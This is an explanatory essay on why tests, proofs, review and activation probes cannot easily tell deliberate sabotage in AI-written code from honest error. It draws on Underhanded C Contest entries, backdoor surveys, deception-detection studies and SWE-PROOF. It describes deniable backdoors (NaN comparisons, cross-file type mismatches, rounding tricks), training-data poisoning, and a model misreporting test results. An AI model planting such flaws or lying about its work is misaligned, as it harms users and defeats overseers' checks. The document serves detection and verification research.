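# What formal checking of generated code cannot reveal about a model's intent

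## What a check on code establishes, and what intent means here

People who accept software written by large language models rely mostly on checks they already used for human programmers: tests, type checkers, static analysers, code review and, for a small amount of critical software, mathematical proof. The strictest of these is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification (a precise statement of what the program must do) under stated assumptions. All of these checks evaluate the program, which leaves open whether the model wrote a flaw by mistake or on purpose. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to keep using the model, because a mistake calls for a repair, while sabotage (work made deliberately worse or harmful while appearing to serve the user's task) casts doubt on everything else the model has written.

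A model acts with intent when it represents a flaw or hidden function as such and produces it for that purpose. This requires neither consciousness nor malice. For example, a model might intentionally produce a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen input or context, called the trigger, switches it on. Tests, proofs and reviews are output checks. They are black-box methods, meaning they use only what the model wrote or did. White-box methods also use the model's weights or the numbers it computes internally while running.

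### From unit tests to proofs

A unit test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass establishes that the program is right on that input, but establishes nothing about other inputs unless someone can argue that they behave alike. The gap is widest in security, because test suites tend to cover the inputs ordinary users send, and attackers send different ones. *SecReason* (2026), a study of code from reasoning models, ran a functional suite and a security suite on each generated program. On one benchmark, CWEval, between 13.2% and 35.6% of the programs that passed the functional suite failed at least one security test, depending on the model.

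A type checker covers every run of the program, but it checks only whether each operation receives a kind of value it can handle. If the type system is sound, a program that passes will never try to add a number to a customer record. But a function that returns the smaller of two numbers when it should return the larger also passes, because it has the same type as the correct function.

Static analysis examines a program's text without running it, looking for patterns that often indicate a fault, such as data from a web request that reaches a database command unfiltered. An analyser that has to give an answer on every program must err either by flagging harmless code or by missing harmful code. A clean report rules out the class of fault the tool looks for if the tool errs towards flagging, but if it errs towards missing, the report establishes only that none of the tool's rules matched.

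A proof has the form "program P meets specification S under assumptions A". *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise version for the proofs that its coding agents construct, in which the specification is a pair of conditions, φ and ψ. For all states s and t, if φ holds of s and running P from s ends in t, then ψ holds between s and t. The claim covers every input that satisfies φ, which no test suite can do, but it applies only to runs that finish. Showing that the program finishes requires a separate proof. If φ allows only the input zero, a proof about a summing loop can be valid without establishing anything about positive inputs.

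A proof about code also depends on its assumptions. Engineers have proved that the implementation of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, follows its specification. According to seL4's overview, the proofs also rule out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows and null-pointer dereferences. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume, among other things, that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct, that the hardware works as specified, and that nobody has tampered with it. *Extracting Herbrand trees from Coq* (2013), a paper on the proof assistant Coq, states that a proof that assumptions U imply specification V does not guarantee that the program satisfies V, only that if someone reports a bug that contradicts V, at least one component has failed to meet its own specification.

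The word "intention" already has a different meaning in this field. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) recounts an argument by the verification researcher Avra Cohn, who described verification as a relation between two mathematical models, one of the chip and one of its designers' intentions. She used "intentions" to mean what the designers want the chip to do. Neither model includes an author's reasons for writing one line instead of another.

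Review, by a person or another model, is the only one of these checks that can find a fault nobody thought to specify, but the verdict is an opinion, and its quality varies. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reviewed their own flawed code and caught 70 of 89 flaws. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Human reviewers have missed more serious faults. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) describes two in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which each went unnoticed for about two years although anyone could read the source. One was Heartbleed, which let attackers read a server's memory. The other arose when a developer for the Debian operating system disabled two lines that a debugging tool had flagged. Those lines supplied most of the randomness for encryption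 keys, and without them an affected machine could generate only 32,767 different key pairs.

### One text, two authors

Some versions of Apple's operating systems contained a fault in the routine that checks a server's signature. In outline, the code ran:

```
if (hash_update_failed)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if (signature_is_wrong)
    goto fail;
```

The repeated line is the fault. In C, an `if` without braces governs only the next statement, so the second jump happens every time. The program never reaches the signature check, the routine reports success, and anyone can impersonate the server. Schneier and colleagues have no reason to think anybody planted the line, but they rate its plausible deniability as high, meaning that such a weakness, once found, could easily pass for an accident. The code would be the same whether the line came from an editing mistake or careful sabotage.

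If an honest author and a malicious one write the same flawed code, no check that takes only the code as input can tell them apart, however accurate it is. A test suite, type checker or proof checker gives the same verdict whenever it is given the same code. A proof fails for both authors if the flaw violates the specification, and succeeds for both if the specification doesn't cover it. A human reviewer or a language model may judge the same code differently on two occasions, but the chance of each verdict does not depend on who wrote it.

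In *Backdoors* (2018), Thomas and Francillon reach the same conclusion about software written by people. They write that, from a purely technical perspective, "a deniable backdoor will be indistinguishable from an accidental vulnerability". Their example is a buffer overflow, a bug that lets an over-long input overwrite neighbouring memory. If the programmer placed it deliberately, it is a backdoor; otherwise it is an ordinary vulnerability that somebody exploited. To tell the two apart, they look outside the finished program, at version-control logs and at whether there was a legitimate reason for the change. They concede that such evidence relies on human intuition and is not proof.

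Identical text is the extreme case. Usually a piece of code is somewhat likelier to come from one kind of author than from the other, and Bayes' rule gives the weight of that evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(code | deliberate) / P(code | honest)

The prior odds are the odds that the author meant harm before anyone reads the code. Reading the code multiplies those odds by a ratio, which is how often a saboteur would write this code divided by how often an honest author would, given the same task. If one change in 10,000 is deliberately harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If the ratio is 20, because the flaw is oddly convenient for an attacker, the odds become 20 to 9,999, or about 1 chance in 500. The same ratio can matter much more where suspicion is already high, raising a prior probability of one in ten to about 69%.

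Insecure code alone is weak evidence of intent, because models often write it unintentionally. On the CWEval figures in *SecReason*, even the model with the lowest rate wrote insecure code in 13.2% of its working programs. If none of those flaws were intentional, a saboteur that wrote insecure code every time would be only 1/0.132, or about 7.6, times as likely as that model to produce a program that fails a security test. For the model with the highest rate, the ceiling is 2.8. Stronger evidence of intent has to come from the particular form of the flaw.

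The form of code is sometimes strong evidence of intent. A login routine that grants access to anyone who types a certain secret username is hard to explain as a slip. Thomas and Francillon class such code as an intentional backdoor, because the program explicitly contains the path from the trigger to the hidden function. All eleven real-world backdoors in their survey were of this type, and they count none as deniable. This is a reason not to overstate the same-text argument, since real saboteurs often leave text that an honest author would hardly write. But the survey covers only backdoors that people found and recognised, so it cannot show how many deniable ones passed for bugs. Manufacturers also often explain even explicit backdoors as leftover debugging functions.

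The argument also applies only to a single text. Suppose that an honest model leaves a certain flaw in one program in ten, whoever the customer is, and that a sabotaging model leaves the same flaw equally often but only in work for one customer. A reader who sees one flawed program without knowing the customer learns nothing about which model wrote it. Ten programs for that customer, all flawed, would be evidence of sabotage if an honest model's errors were independent, because it would then produce such a run with a probability of one in ten billion. But the errors may well not be independent. *Broken by Default* found that models fail consistently on certain tasks, especially memory allocation, so a customer who orders only such code would see the same run from an honest model. Flaws suggest intent when they depend on something that should make no difference to an honest author, such as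 the customer's identity, so an investigator has to vary the context and keep the task fixed.

This argument is different from Rice's theorem, though the two are easy to confuse. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, such as halting on every input, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. People can still prove things about particular programs, as the engineers of seL4 did. The same-text argument would hold even if an oracle could answer every question about behaviour, because why someone wrote a line is a fact about how the text came to exist. The effect of the repeated line in Apple's routine is now known exactly, but that knowledge doesn't establish why its author typed it.

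### Flawed, known and intended

Discussions of insecure generated code often conflate three claims: that the code is flawed, that the model knows it is flawed, and that the model wrote the flaw on purpose. Output checks can settle the first, which is about whether the program meets a standard. The other two are about the model, and a good deal of evidence shows that one can be true without the other.

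*SoK* (2026), a survey and test of AI systems that write code, questioned models on rules from two established catalogues of secure-coding practice before asking them for code, and found that they broadly knew the rules. A model that knows a rule and breaks it has failed to apply it, but may not have recognised the breach in the line it was writing. Two studies looked inside models for that recognition. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) found that models' internal representations separate secure from vulnerable code far better than the models' answers do when they are asked directly. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) measured how closely each generated token aligned with an internal representation of code security, and concluded that models are often aware of a security flaw while they generate it.

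A model can identify a code pattern as insecure and still produce it because the pattern is the usual continuation. *Broken by Default* points out that most C code on the internet requests memory without guarding against overflow, and suggests that models have learned this habit as correct. Explicit instructions to add the guard had no measurable effect on those tasks. Calling the flaw intended requires evidence that it served a goal, for instance that it appears when it would help the goal and disappears when it would not.

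Whether a model intended a flaw matters for practical decisions. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) observes that one dangerous action on its own may be hard to tell from a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a stronger reason to expect more such actions. A model may also try to break a program and fail, in which case every output check will correctly pass the code despite the model's intent.

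### What a model says and what it believes

A program makes no assertions, so it cannot be a lie, but a model can lie in what it says about the program. Much of the research on detecting deception therefore works with statements. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) builds its detectors around the knowing falsehood, a statement that a model makes while believing it to be false. Formally, a transcript contains a knowing falsehood for model M if the final response asserts at least one statement s such that M, given everything that precedes the response, believes not-s. Because the definition depends on the model's belief and not on the facts, a true statement can be a knowing falsehood if the model wrongly believes it to be false.

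Belief is difficult to establish, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for it. The transcript may contain clear evidence for the fact, as when a tool reports that four tests failed and the model then tells the user that all of them passed. The model may give one answer when nothing is at stake and the opposite answer under pressure likely to make it distort the truth. Or the model may have been trained in a way that let it succeed only by taking the fact as true.

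They call a knowing falsehood contextual when the transcript alone supplies the evidence, so a careful reader can catch it by comparing the model's report with the tool's output. They call all other knowing falsehoods introspective. For example, a model's denial that it has a hidden goal is a lie if the model believes it has one and honest if it doesn't believe so, but the words are the same. The same-text argument therefore applies fully to introspective falsehoods but hardly at all to contextual ones.

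A knowing falsehood is narrower than deception, and it does not establish intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude deceptive purpose and statements that are true but misleading. Cooney and colleagues likewise define lying by belief alone. They warn that a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may have learned the reply as a conditioned reflex with no sense of asserting a falsehood. To get from code to a statement, researchers can ask the model a question after it has acted, such as whether it did anything the user did not ask for. They then fill in the answer "No" for it and examine the model's internal activity as it processes that denial.

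### Reading activations with a probe

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and these vectors are the model's activations. In the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B each vector has 4,096 entries. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The commonest type is the linear probe, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception detectors, uses as its baseline:

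score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

In this formula, h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Adding the number b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so the score can serve as a probability. For example, with only three entries, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the score is about 0.69.

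To train the probe, researchers collect activations from examples with known labels, such as lies and honest answers, and adjust w and b until lies score near 1 and honest answers near 0. The language model does not change. For Qwen3.5-9B, a linear probe on one layer has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while the model has billions. A simpler method subtracts the average activation over the honest answers from the average over the lies and uses the difference as w.

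Probes offer a way around the same-text argument because activations depend on the model's weights and everything earlier in its context, including instructions that a reader of the code never sees. Two models can therefore write the same line with different activations. This holds only if the activations come from the model that wrote the code, in the context in which it wrote it. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, ran transcripts of Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained its probes on the second model's activations. That can be a good way to read a transcript, but it is still an output check, since everything the probe receives derives from what Gemini wrote and did.

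A probe also learns whatever separates the labelled examples, which may not be what the researcher meant to detect. If the lies in the training set all come from role-play and the honest answers from ordinary conversation, a probe can score well by detecting role-play. A probe for vulnerable code may find flaws that the model recognises, but it would respond the same way whether a flaw came from a bad habit or from deliberate sabotage.

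### Recall, false alarms and rare events

Recall is the share of bad cases that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a case, raises both. AUROC summarises the detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the bad case scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, and the AUROC is 0.75.

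A probe with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at any usable threshold, because AUROC covers all thresholds, and most of them would produce far too many false alarms. In *AgentDecept*, the best probe for records in which the agent falsified something reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of those records when the threshold was set to raise an alarm on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to 1%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 39% of harmless fifty-turn sessions, if the errors were independent.

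Sabotage is even harder to detect reliably when it is rare. Suppose that one code change in 10,000 is sabotage and that a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which is better than many published results. Among a million changes, the detector catches 95 of the 100 sabotaged ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. That is about 105 false alarms for every true one, so a flagged change has less than a 1% chance of being sabotage. For an alarm to be right half the time at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in 10,500.

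An organisation might accept a hundred wasted investigations for each act of sabotage it finds, if investigations take little work and sabotage does a lot of damage. But an engineer who opens a flagged change and finds a missing bounds check has confirmed only that the code is flawed. If an honest model would often have written the same thing, reading the code more closely will not tell the engineer whether the model introduced the flaw on purpose.

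## The Underhanded C Contest: malicious code built to look like a mistake

In 2005 Scott Craver, an information security professor at Binghamton University, started the Underhanded C Contest, a competition for malicious programs that look honest. It ran eight times, from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2015. Each time, entrants had to write C code that performed a simple data-processing task and secretly met a malicious goal set by the contest, such as miscounting votes or skimming money from transactions, yet would pass review by other programmers. According to its *FAQ*, the contest was inspired by the 2004 Obfuscated V Contest, in which programmers wrote vote counters that miscounted. Craver was struck that such a short program could fail only on election day, so nobody would notice the bug in testing.

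Entrants explained the trick in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without knowing what it was. These explanations make the contest useful for studying intent, because readers normally have to infer why somebody wrote a flaw, but here the author has stated the reason in writing.

### Points for deniability

The rules favoured short, readable code that still looked innocent when an editor coloured its syntax. They also gave more points to a bug that could pass for an honest error if somebody found it. The Underhanded C Contest's *The 2009 challenge* (2009) described such a bug as "plausibly deniable as a newbie coding mistake". That year's task was to write a program for routing airline luggage that misdirected a bag whenever a check-in clerk typed the right comment. One runner-up wrote a text-comparison function that confused the digit 0 with the marker that ends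 a string in C, so a comment that began with a zero made the luggage record disappear from the results. The judges admired the deliberately clumsy code around the bug, which made it look like "a sophomoric mistake rather than an intentional backdoor".

In 2014, the task was to scan messages on a social network for the government while secretly tipping off the people under surveillance. Craver (2014), in *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open*, called deniability "particularly crucial" that year because a programmer who leaked such information on purpose would be in serious trouble. One 2013 entry fell short on deniability because it relied on a line so strange that, in Craver's view, anyone who noticed it would know it was intentional.

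How somebody uses a flaw can be evidence of intent even when the code offers none. One luggage program in the 2009 contest passed the clerk's comment to a database without filtering it, which is a common beginner's error. The programmer could have claimed it was a mistake, but the clerk had no such excuse, because a comment that exploited the flaw had to look like an attack on a database.

### A detector that certifies a fake warhead

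In the 2015 challenge, two countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads. Inspectors must confirm that each warhead contains real fissile material, such as plutonium, but a full scan would reveal secrets about its design. The countries therefore agree on a program that compares the scan with a trusted reference and outputs only yes or no. The scan is a gamma-ray spectrum, a list of counts with one entry, or bin, for each range of energies. Plutonium produces a recognisable pattern of peaks in it. Entrants had to write a comparison function that normally rejected scans that didn't match, but answered yes to a fake under conditions the country presenting the warhead could arrange.

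The contest received more than 40 entries, and about a third of them used the same trick, as Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, explains. Computers store most fractional numbers in a floating-point format, which includes a special value called NaN, for "not a number". A calculation with no defined result, such as zero divided by zero, produces NaN, and later calculations usually pass it on. A comparison such as "less than" must still come out true or false, however, and with NaN it comes out false. In simplified form, the entries did this:

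```
double score = similarity(test, reference);

if (score < threshold)
    return 0;    /* no match */
return 1;        /* match */
```

The code is correct for any ordinary score. If the score is NaN, the condition is false, so the program skips the first `return` and the detector reports a match. If the code instead returned 1 only when the score was at least the threshold, it would give the same results for ordinary scores but reject NaN. An honest programmer might write either version without thinking about the difference.

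The harder part is to make a NaN appear. An entry by Peter Eastman subtracted the normal background radiation from both spectra, replaced negative results with zero, and computed a correlation, which involves dividing by how much the values vary. Suppose there are three bins, each with a background of 5, and the test object registers 4, 5 and 3. After the subtraction the test spectrum is 0, 0, 0, which doesn't vary, so the correlation is zero divided by zero, which gives NaN, and the detector certifies an object that shows nothing above background.

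Few of the NaN entries reached the shortlist. Some assumed that the host country could tamper with the input directly, and others needed contrived conditions. Craver also thought that division without a check for zero would attract a reviewer's attention. Michael Dunphy's entry avoided that problem by including a check that did nothing. Because a character was missing from a function's declaration, the function recorded the error in its own copy of a variable, which the rest of the program did not use. Philipp Klenze, a runner-up, used a legitimate statistical formula for comparing counts, but its intermediate values became too large for the computer once a bin held about 1,700 counts. A host country could plausibly produce a peak of that size.

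Linus Åkesson's winning program, which does not use NaN, has 66 lines in three files. Two of the files use different byte sizes for each measurement. One uses the project's own definition of the number type. The other omits the project's header (a file of shared definitions) and picks up a standard definition with the same name but a different size, so the comparison routine misreads the data. It ignores half of the spectrum, and in the other half it detects the positions of the peaks but hardly their heights, so a warhead with only a fraction of the declared material can pass. Craver found nothing suspicious in the rest of the code. Åkesson (2016), in *Faking Fissile Material*, describes the contest's aim as covert behaviour that "can plausibly be explained away as a bug", and Åkesson's written confession introduces the trick under the heading "The mistake".

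### Which checks would have caught the entries

Tests with odd inputs would have exposed many of these entries. Eastman's detector reports a match when a spectrum has nothing above background, and a mismatched pair with one very tall peak would have revealed a fault in Klenze's. But a test suite can look thorough and still avoid the inputs that trigger the fault. The official documentation that Åkesson wrote for the winning entry reports a trial on 1,000 pairs of spectra from the same artificial material and 1,000 pairs from different ones, none of them forgeries. The detector separated the two groups well, and the document recommends a threshold of 0.6. In the confession, Åkesson tried 1,000 crude fakes, each with 10% of the real material. Many failed, but a cheating country would need only one good fake, and the example Åkesson shows passes at thresholds up to 0.72. A tester would have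 found the fault by adding a large false peak to the half of the spectrum that the routine ignores and checking whether the detector rejected it.

In some entries, the bug depended on the state of the computer rather than on the scan. Two misbehaved when someone changed the number of available processors during the calculation. Another turned all the measurements negative if the system clock ran backwards during the scan. No choice of spectrum triggers such a bug, so a tester would also have to vary the machine's conditions.

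Stricter type checking would have caught the winning entry. C compiles each file separately, and each of Åkesson's files is consistent on its own. A language that checks function calls across files would reject the program. Even in C, the compiler would have reported the conflict between the two definitions if every file had to include the header that declares its functions. Type checking helps less against NaN, which is a legitimate floating-point value in most languages. According to Craver, the NaN trick works because a true-or-false variable cannot hold an undefined result.

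A static analyser that tracks the possible values of floating-point variables could warn that Eastman's divisor may be zero. It would also need to model rounding to catch an entry by Stephen Dolan. That program added up the squared differences between two spectra, then subtracted the largest square, supposedly to discount a single outlier. If the first difference is a billion times as large as the others, its square is so large that adding the other squares doesn't change the stored total. Subtracting the largest square then leaves exactly zero, which the program treats as a perfect match. Every step is a legal operation on ordinary numbers, and none produces a NaN.

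With a complete specification, a proof attempt would have failed on any of these programs, but the challenge did not supply one. The Underhanded C Contest's *This Year* (2015) let entrants choose any formula that was "justifiably accurate", meaning that very similar signals should match at a reasonable threshold and clearly different ones should fail at some threshold. To complete the specification, someone would have had to define "very similar" and decide what the detector must do when the formula has no defined value. A program with the NaN bug would satisfy a specification that merely restated the code by requiring rejection exactly when the computed score is below the threshold. The problem extended beyond the contest. The sponsor, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and other weapons threats. Its announcement of the winner, *“Underhanded C” Contest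 Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, stated that there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms-control software.

### Wheeler's five countermeasures

Of the studies discussed here, only *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020), a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, quantifies how well simple checks work against such code. It examines 40 vote-counting programs in C or C++ from the Obfuscated V Contest, two of them Wheeler's own. The Underhanded C Contest publishes only its winners and some other entries, and Wheeler had asked for the full set but did not receive it. Nine of the 40 programs were meant to cheat only on a particular date. The other 31 miscount on any day, and Wheeler judged that good tests would expose all 31.

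Wheeler then chose five countermeasures and worked out which programs each would stop. Some programs fell to more than one.

| Countermeasure | Programs stopped, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Warnings from the GCC compiler, with many optional ones switched on | 15 |
| Strict limits on C's `#define`, which replaces one piece of text with another before compilation | 9 |
| A ban on names that look like digits, such as a lower-case L for 1 | 8 |
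| AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs | 5 |
| Syntax colouring and reformatting that reveal code hidden in comments | 2 |

Together they stopped 30 of the 40. GCC should have caught one more, but a defect in its check for misleading indentation let the program through. Wheeler thought that six of the remaining nine would look suspicious to a human reviewer, which left three that were neither detectable nor suspicious. One of those programs should have accepted both "n" and "N" as a vote for Ralph Nader, but it tested for the lower-case letter twice.

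The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to find flaws, but 75% is probably too optimistic as a forecast. Wheeler acknowledges choosing the countermeasures after studying the programs, and explains that the aim was only to show that a small set of simple measures can often work. The AddressSanitizer figure is a prediction, since Wheeler did not run the tool on every program. The study also gives no false-positive rate, because it did not apply the countermeasures to honest code. The 75% also depends on the mix of tricks in the programs. Eight of the 40 were caught by the rule about look-alike names, which would not catch a trick that relies on a NaN. AddressSanitizer would also miss the winning program of 2015, because the numbers that program misreads all lie inside memory it is allowed to use.

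The code was hard to read even for someone who knew it was malicious. In four cases, Wheeler found that the contest's own account of the trick was wrong, misleading or missing the code that did the damage. Reading the code became easier with practice, and Wheeler suggests training reviewers on samples like these.

### Finding the flaw and judging the author

Wheeler says such simple tools succeeded because many entries exploited common programming mistakes, such as writing `=` (assign a value) instead of `==` (compare two values). This also limits what a warning can reveal about the author. GCC warns about a misplaced `=` because honest programmers make that mistake, and it gives the same warning when a saboteur does it on purpose.

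The contest made intent harder to infer by design, because it gave points for deniability, which favored flaws that an honest author would have been almost as likely to write. Nobody gave the same tasks to honest programmers and counted how often the same bugs appeared, so it is unknown how close the entrants came to writing such flaws. Wheeler marked 15 of the 40 programs as suspicious, meaning that they would attract a second look, not that they looked deliberate. Some of these redefined basic parts of the C language for no good reason, which is hard to excuse, but another only used a lower-case "k" where it needed a capital.

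Outside a contest, nobody confesses to planting the flaw, and people who argue about intent soon turn to evidence other than the code. Schneier (2014) discussed Apple's repeated `goto fail` line in *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?* and listed three marks of a good backdoor: a low chance of discovery, high deniability and few conspirators. The flaw fitted these well, but Schneier still answered "I have no idea". Steve Bellovin, in *Speculation About Goto Fail* (2014), did not think the flaw was a deliberate attack, and argued that even if it was, the attacker was not the US National Security Agency or a similar organisation. An agency with secret access to Apple's source code would not have risked losing that access in an Apple investigation by planting something so visible and clumsy.

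Schneier expected that Apple could settle the matter by checking its records to see which login made the change. But a login identifies only an account, so investigators would still have to find out who was using it and what that person was trying to do.

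## Machine-checked proofs of AI-written code, and what their specifications leave out

Supporters of formal verification argue that it can protect users from deniable flaws without anyone having to investigate the author. If a proof shows that a program cannot do anything harmful, its users are safe whether the author was honest, careless or hostile. Until recently this had little practical value, because proofs took so much work. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that, as of 2009, verifying the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Language models can now write many such proofs, so verification could become routine for the code they generate.

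### Why a proof might make intent irrelevant

Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) applies the argument to sabotage. De Moura created Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them. The essay considers an attacker who poisons a model's training data, or compromises the service that delivers the model, to plant subtle vulnerabilities in everything the model writes. Reviewers cannot reliably find such flaws, and the attacker can study the test suite and choose bugs that it misses. De Moura's remedy is a formal specification, because it defines correct behaviour independently of the model that wrote the code. "A proof cannot be gamed", de Moura writes, because it covers all inputs.

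One of de Moura's examples is an encryption library that an AI has rewritten. The new code passes every test, but one of its branches depends on bits of the secret key, so an attacker who measures running times can learn something about the key. If the specification forbids any branch or memory access that depends on the key, the proof fails, whether the branch was a mistake or a deliberate leak.

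Kleppmann, a computer scientist, concludes that nobody would need to look at AI-generated code that came with a proof, just as programmers don't look at the machine code their compilers produce. A model that invents a false proof does no damage, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark similarly has a person write the specification and an AI write the program and the proof. The person then needs only a small program to check the proof.

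The checker should be small because everyone has to trust it. De Moura says a suitable one is a few thousand lines long, which an expert can read in full. Lean (2026) lists independent checkers written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and points out that a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that neither would catch alone.

Let B be the set of everything the program can do, S the set of everything the specification allows, and H the set of everything harmful. A proof establishes that B lies inside S, provided its assumptions hold. If S and H have nothing in common, then neither do B and H. This reasoning is valid no matter who wrote the program, so a saboteur gains nothing from being good at writing deniable code. The conclusion can be false only if the specification allows something harmful or one of the proof's assumptions is false.

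### 500 real repairs with proofs

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured what specifications and proofs add to realistic programming work. They began with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues reported in real Python projects, each with the human developers' fix and hidden tests for judging a model's fix. They then built a pipeline in which language models wrote a formal specification for each issue and a reference version of the fix that provably meets it.

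In one of the issues, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it computed the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each of its four sides. Without the second requirement, an enormous box would also satisfy the specification.

Proving everything a fix relies on would be unmanageable, since each function calls others. The pipeline therefore describes the existing functions with axioms, which the proof assumes. For the histogram, the axiom states that a certain Matplotlib function, when set to keep all points, returns exactly those points. The pipeline tested each axiom by running the real function on random inputs and on awkward ones that a model chose.

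Ma and colleagues accepted a specification only if the reference fix satisfied it and the original buggy code did not. Most small changes to the reference fix also had to break the proof. Language models acting as auditors then tried to write a wrong program that would still pass. The verification tools use their own languages or a restricted form of Python, so the proof covers a rewritten version of the fix, not the patch that runs in the project. The pipeline compared the rewritten fix with the real function on at least 100,000 inputs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the whole chain, from a verified program to a resolved issue, is not itself a proof.

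They then tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help. The ranges in the table cover three verification tools.

| What the model had | Issues on which its patch passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue and the project's code | 85.0% |
| The same, plus the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and instructions to write its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
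| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

For each unaided patch that passed, auditors looked for an input on which it behaved differently from the human fix. They found one for 134 of the 425 passing patches, or nearly a third. Excluding those patches lowered the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues describe the loss as about a quarter of the passing patches, but the 26.8-point drop is a share of all 500 issues. The counterexamples came from newly written tests, not from failed proofs. Some may reflect a choice that the issue left open, since auditors compared each patch with only one human fix.

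A correct formal specification raised the success rate from 85.0% to about 95%. Learning where the fix belonged accounted for 3.2 points of the gain. The rest apparently came from the specification's description of the desired behaviour, because the English version helped even more. That description was unusually good because the pipeline that wrote the specifications had access to the human fix and the hidden tests, which an ordinary customer does not have. The pipeline adjusted the specifications until a program that met them should pass those tests.

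The proof matters when the checks are stricter. With a correct formal specification, the average success rate was still 94.2% when the model also had to prove that its program met the specification and auditors had to agree that the patch matched the program. With the English specification, the rate fell from 97.8% to 80.0% after a search for differences from the human fix. But the 94.2% and 80.0% come from different checks. A proof rules out every violation of the specification, while a search against the human fix can also find differences that the specification doesn't cover.

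Opus 4.8 did no better when it had to write its own specification than when it worked without one. It averaged 84.8% on the hidden tests, and 84.7% when a proof was also required. The proofs therefore filtered out almost nothing, even though the search had found many faulty patches among those the unaided model wrote. This is probably because the model's specifications didn't cover the faults. In a separate experiment, auditors accepted only 56% of the specifications that Opus 4.8 wrote. The most common failing, in 42.5% of cases, was a lack of faithfulness, meaning the specification covered only part of the behaviour the issue called for. For example, it might describe one function correctly but omit another that also needed to change.

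Poor specifications and failed repairs tended to occur together. Auditors, which were themselves language models and therefore fallible, rejected 92.3% of the specifications for issues that Opus 4.8 failed to resolve, but also 50.5% of those for issues it resolved. If their verdicts are roughly right, about half of the successful patches came with a specification that would not have protected the user from a bad patch.

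### A sorting routine that returns nothing

A function that sorts a list of numbers shows how a specification can be true, relevant and still inadequate. Suppose that it requires only an ordered result:

for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

The following program satisfies it:

```
def sort(items):
    return []
```

An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the requirement holds whatever the input was. A proof checker will correctly accept the proof.

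Requiring the output to be as long as the input excludes the empty list but allows a list of zeros. Also requiring the two lists to contain the same values excludes the zeros, but the program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. The missing condition is that the output must be a permutation of the input, meaning that each value occurs equally often in both.

If the specification requires the output to be an ordered permutation of the input, only one output is possible for any list of whole numbers. Neither a bug nor a saboteur can change it, so intent doesn't affect the returned list. But when the items are records, the specification may allow more than one order. If a shopping site sorts products by price, for example, those with the same price can appear in any order, so a program that always puts one seller's products first among them would still satisfy the specification.

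The specification also covers only the returned list. A program could satisfy it and still wait an hour whenever a certain name appears in the list, delete a file, or send a copy of the list to a stranger. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, use the same permutation condition in a specification for sorting every third item of a list. They deliberately leave out memory layout and runtime errors because their specifications describe only the relation between input and output.

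Verification can cover some of these effects if somebody asks for it. ACSL, a specification language for C, has a clause that forbids a function from changing any memory its caller can see. In Lean, an ordinary function from lists to lists cannot open a network connection unless it calls code from outside the language. But some effects are hard to express with the usual conditions on input and output. When Ma and colleagues extended their pipeline to 266 larger Python tasks, these conditions could not capture any of the changes in 22 of them. Most of those 22 only renamed or moved code, but some changed side effects.

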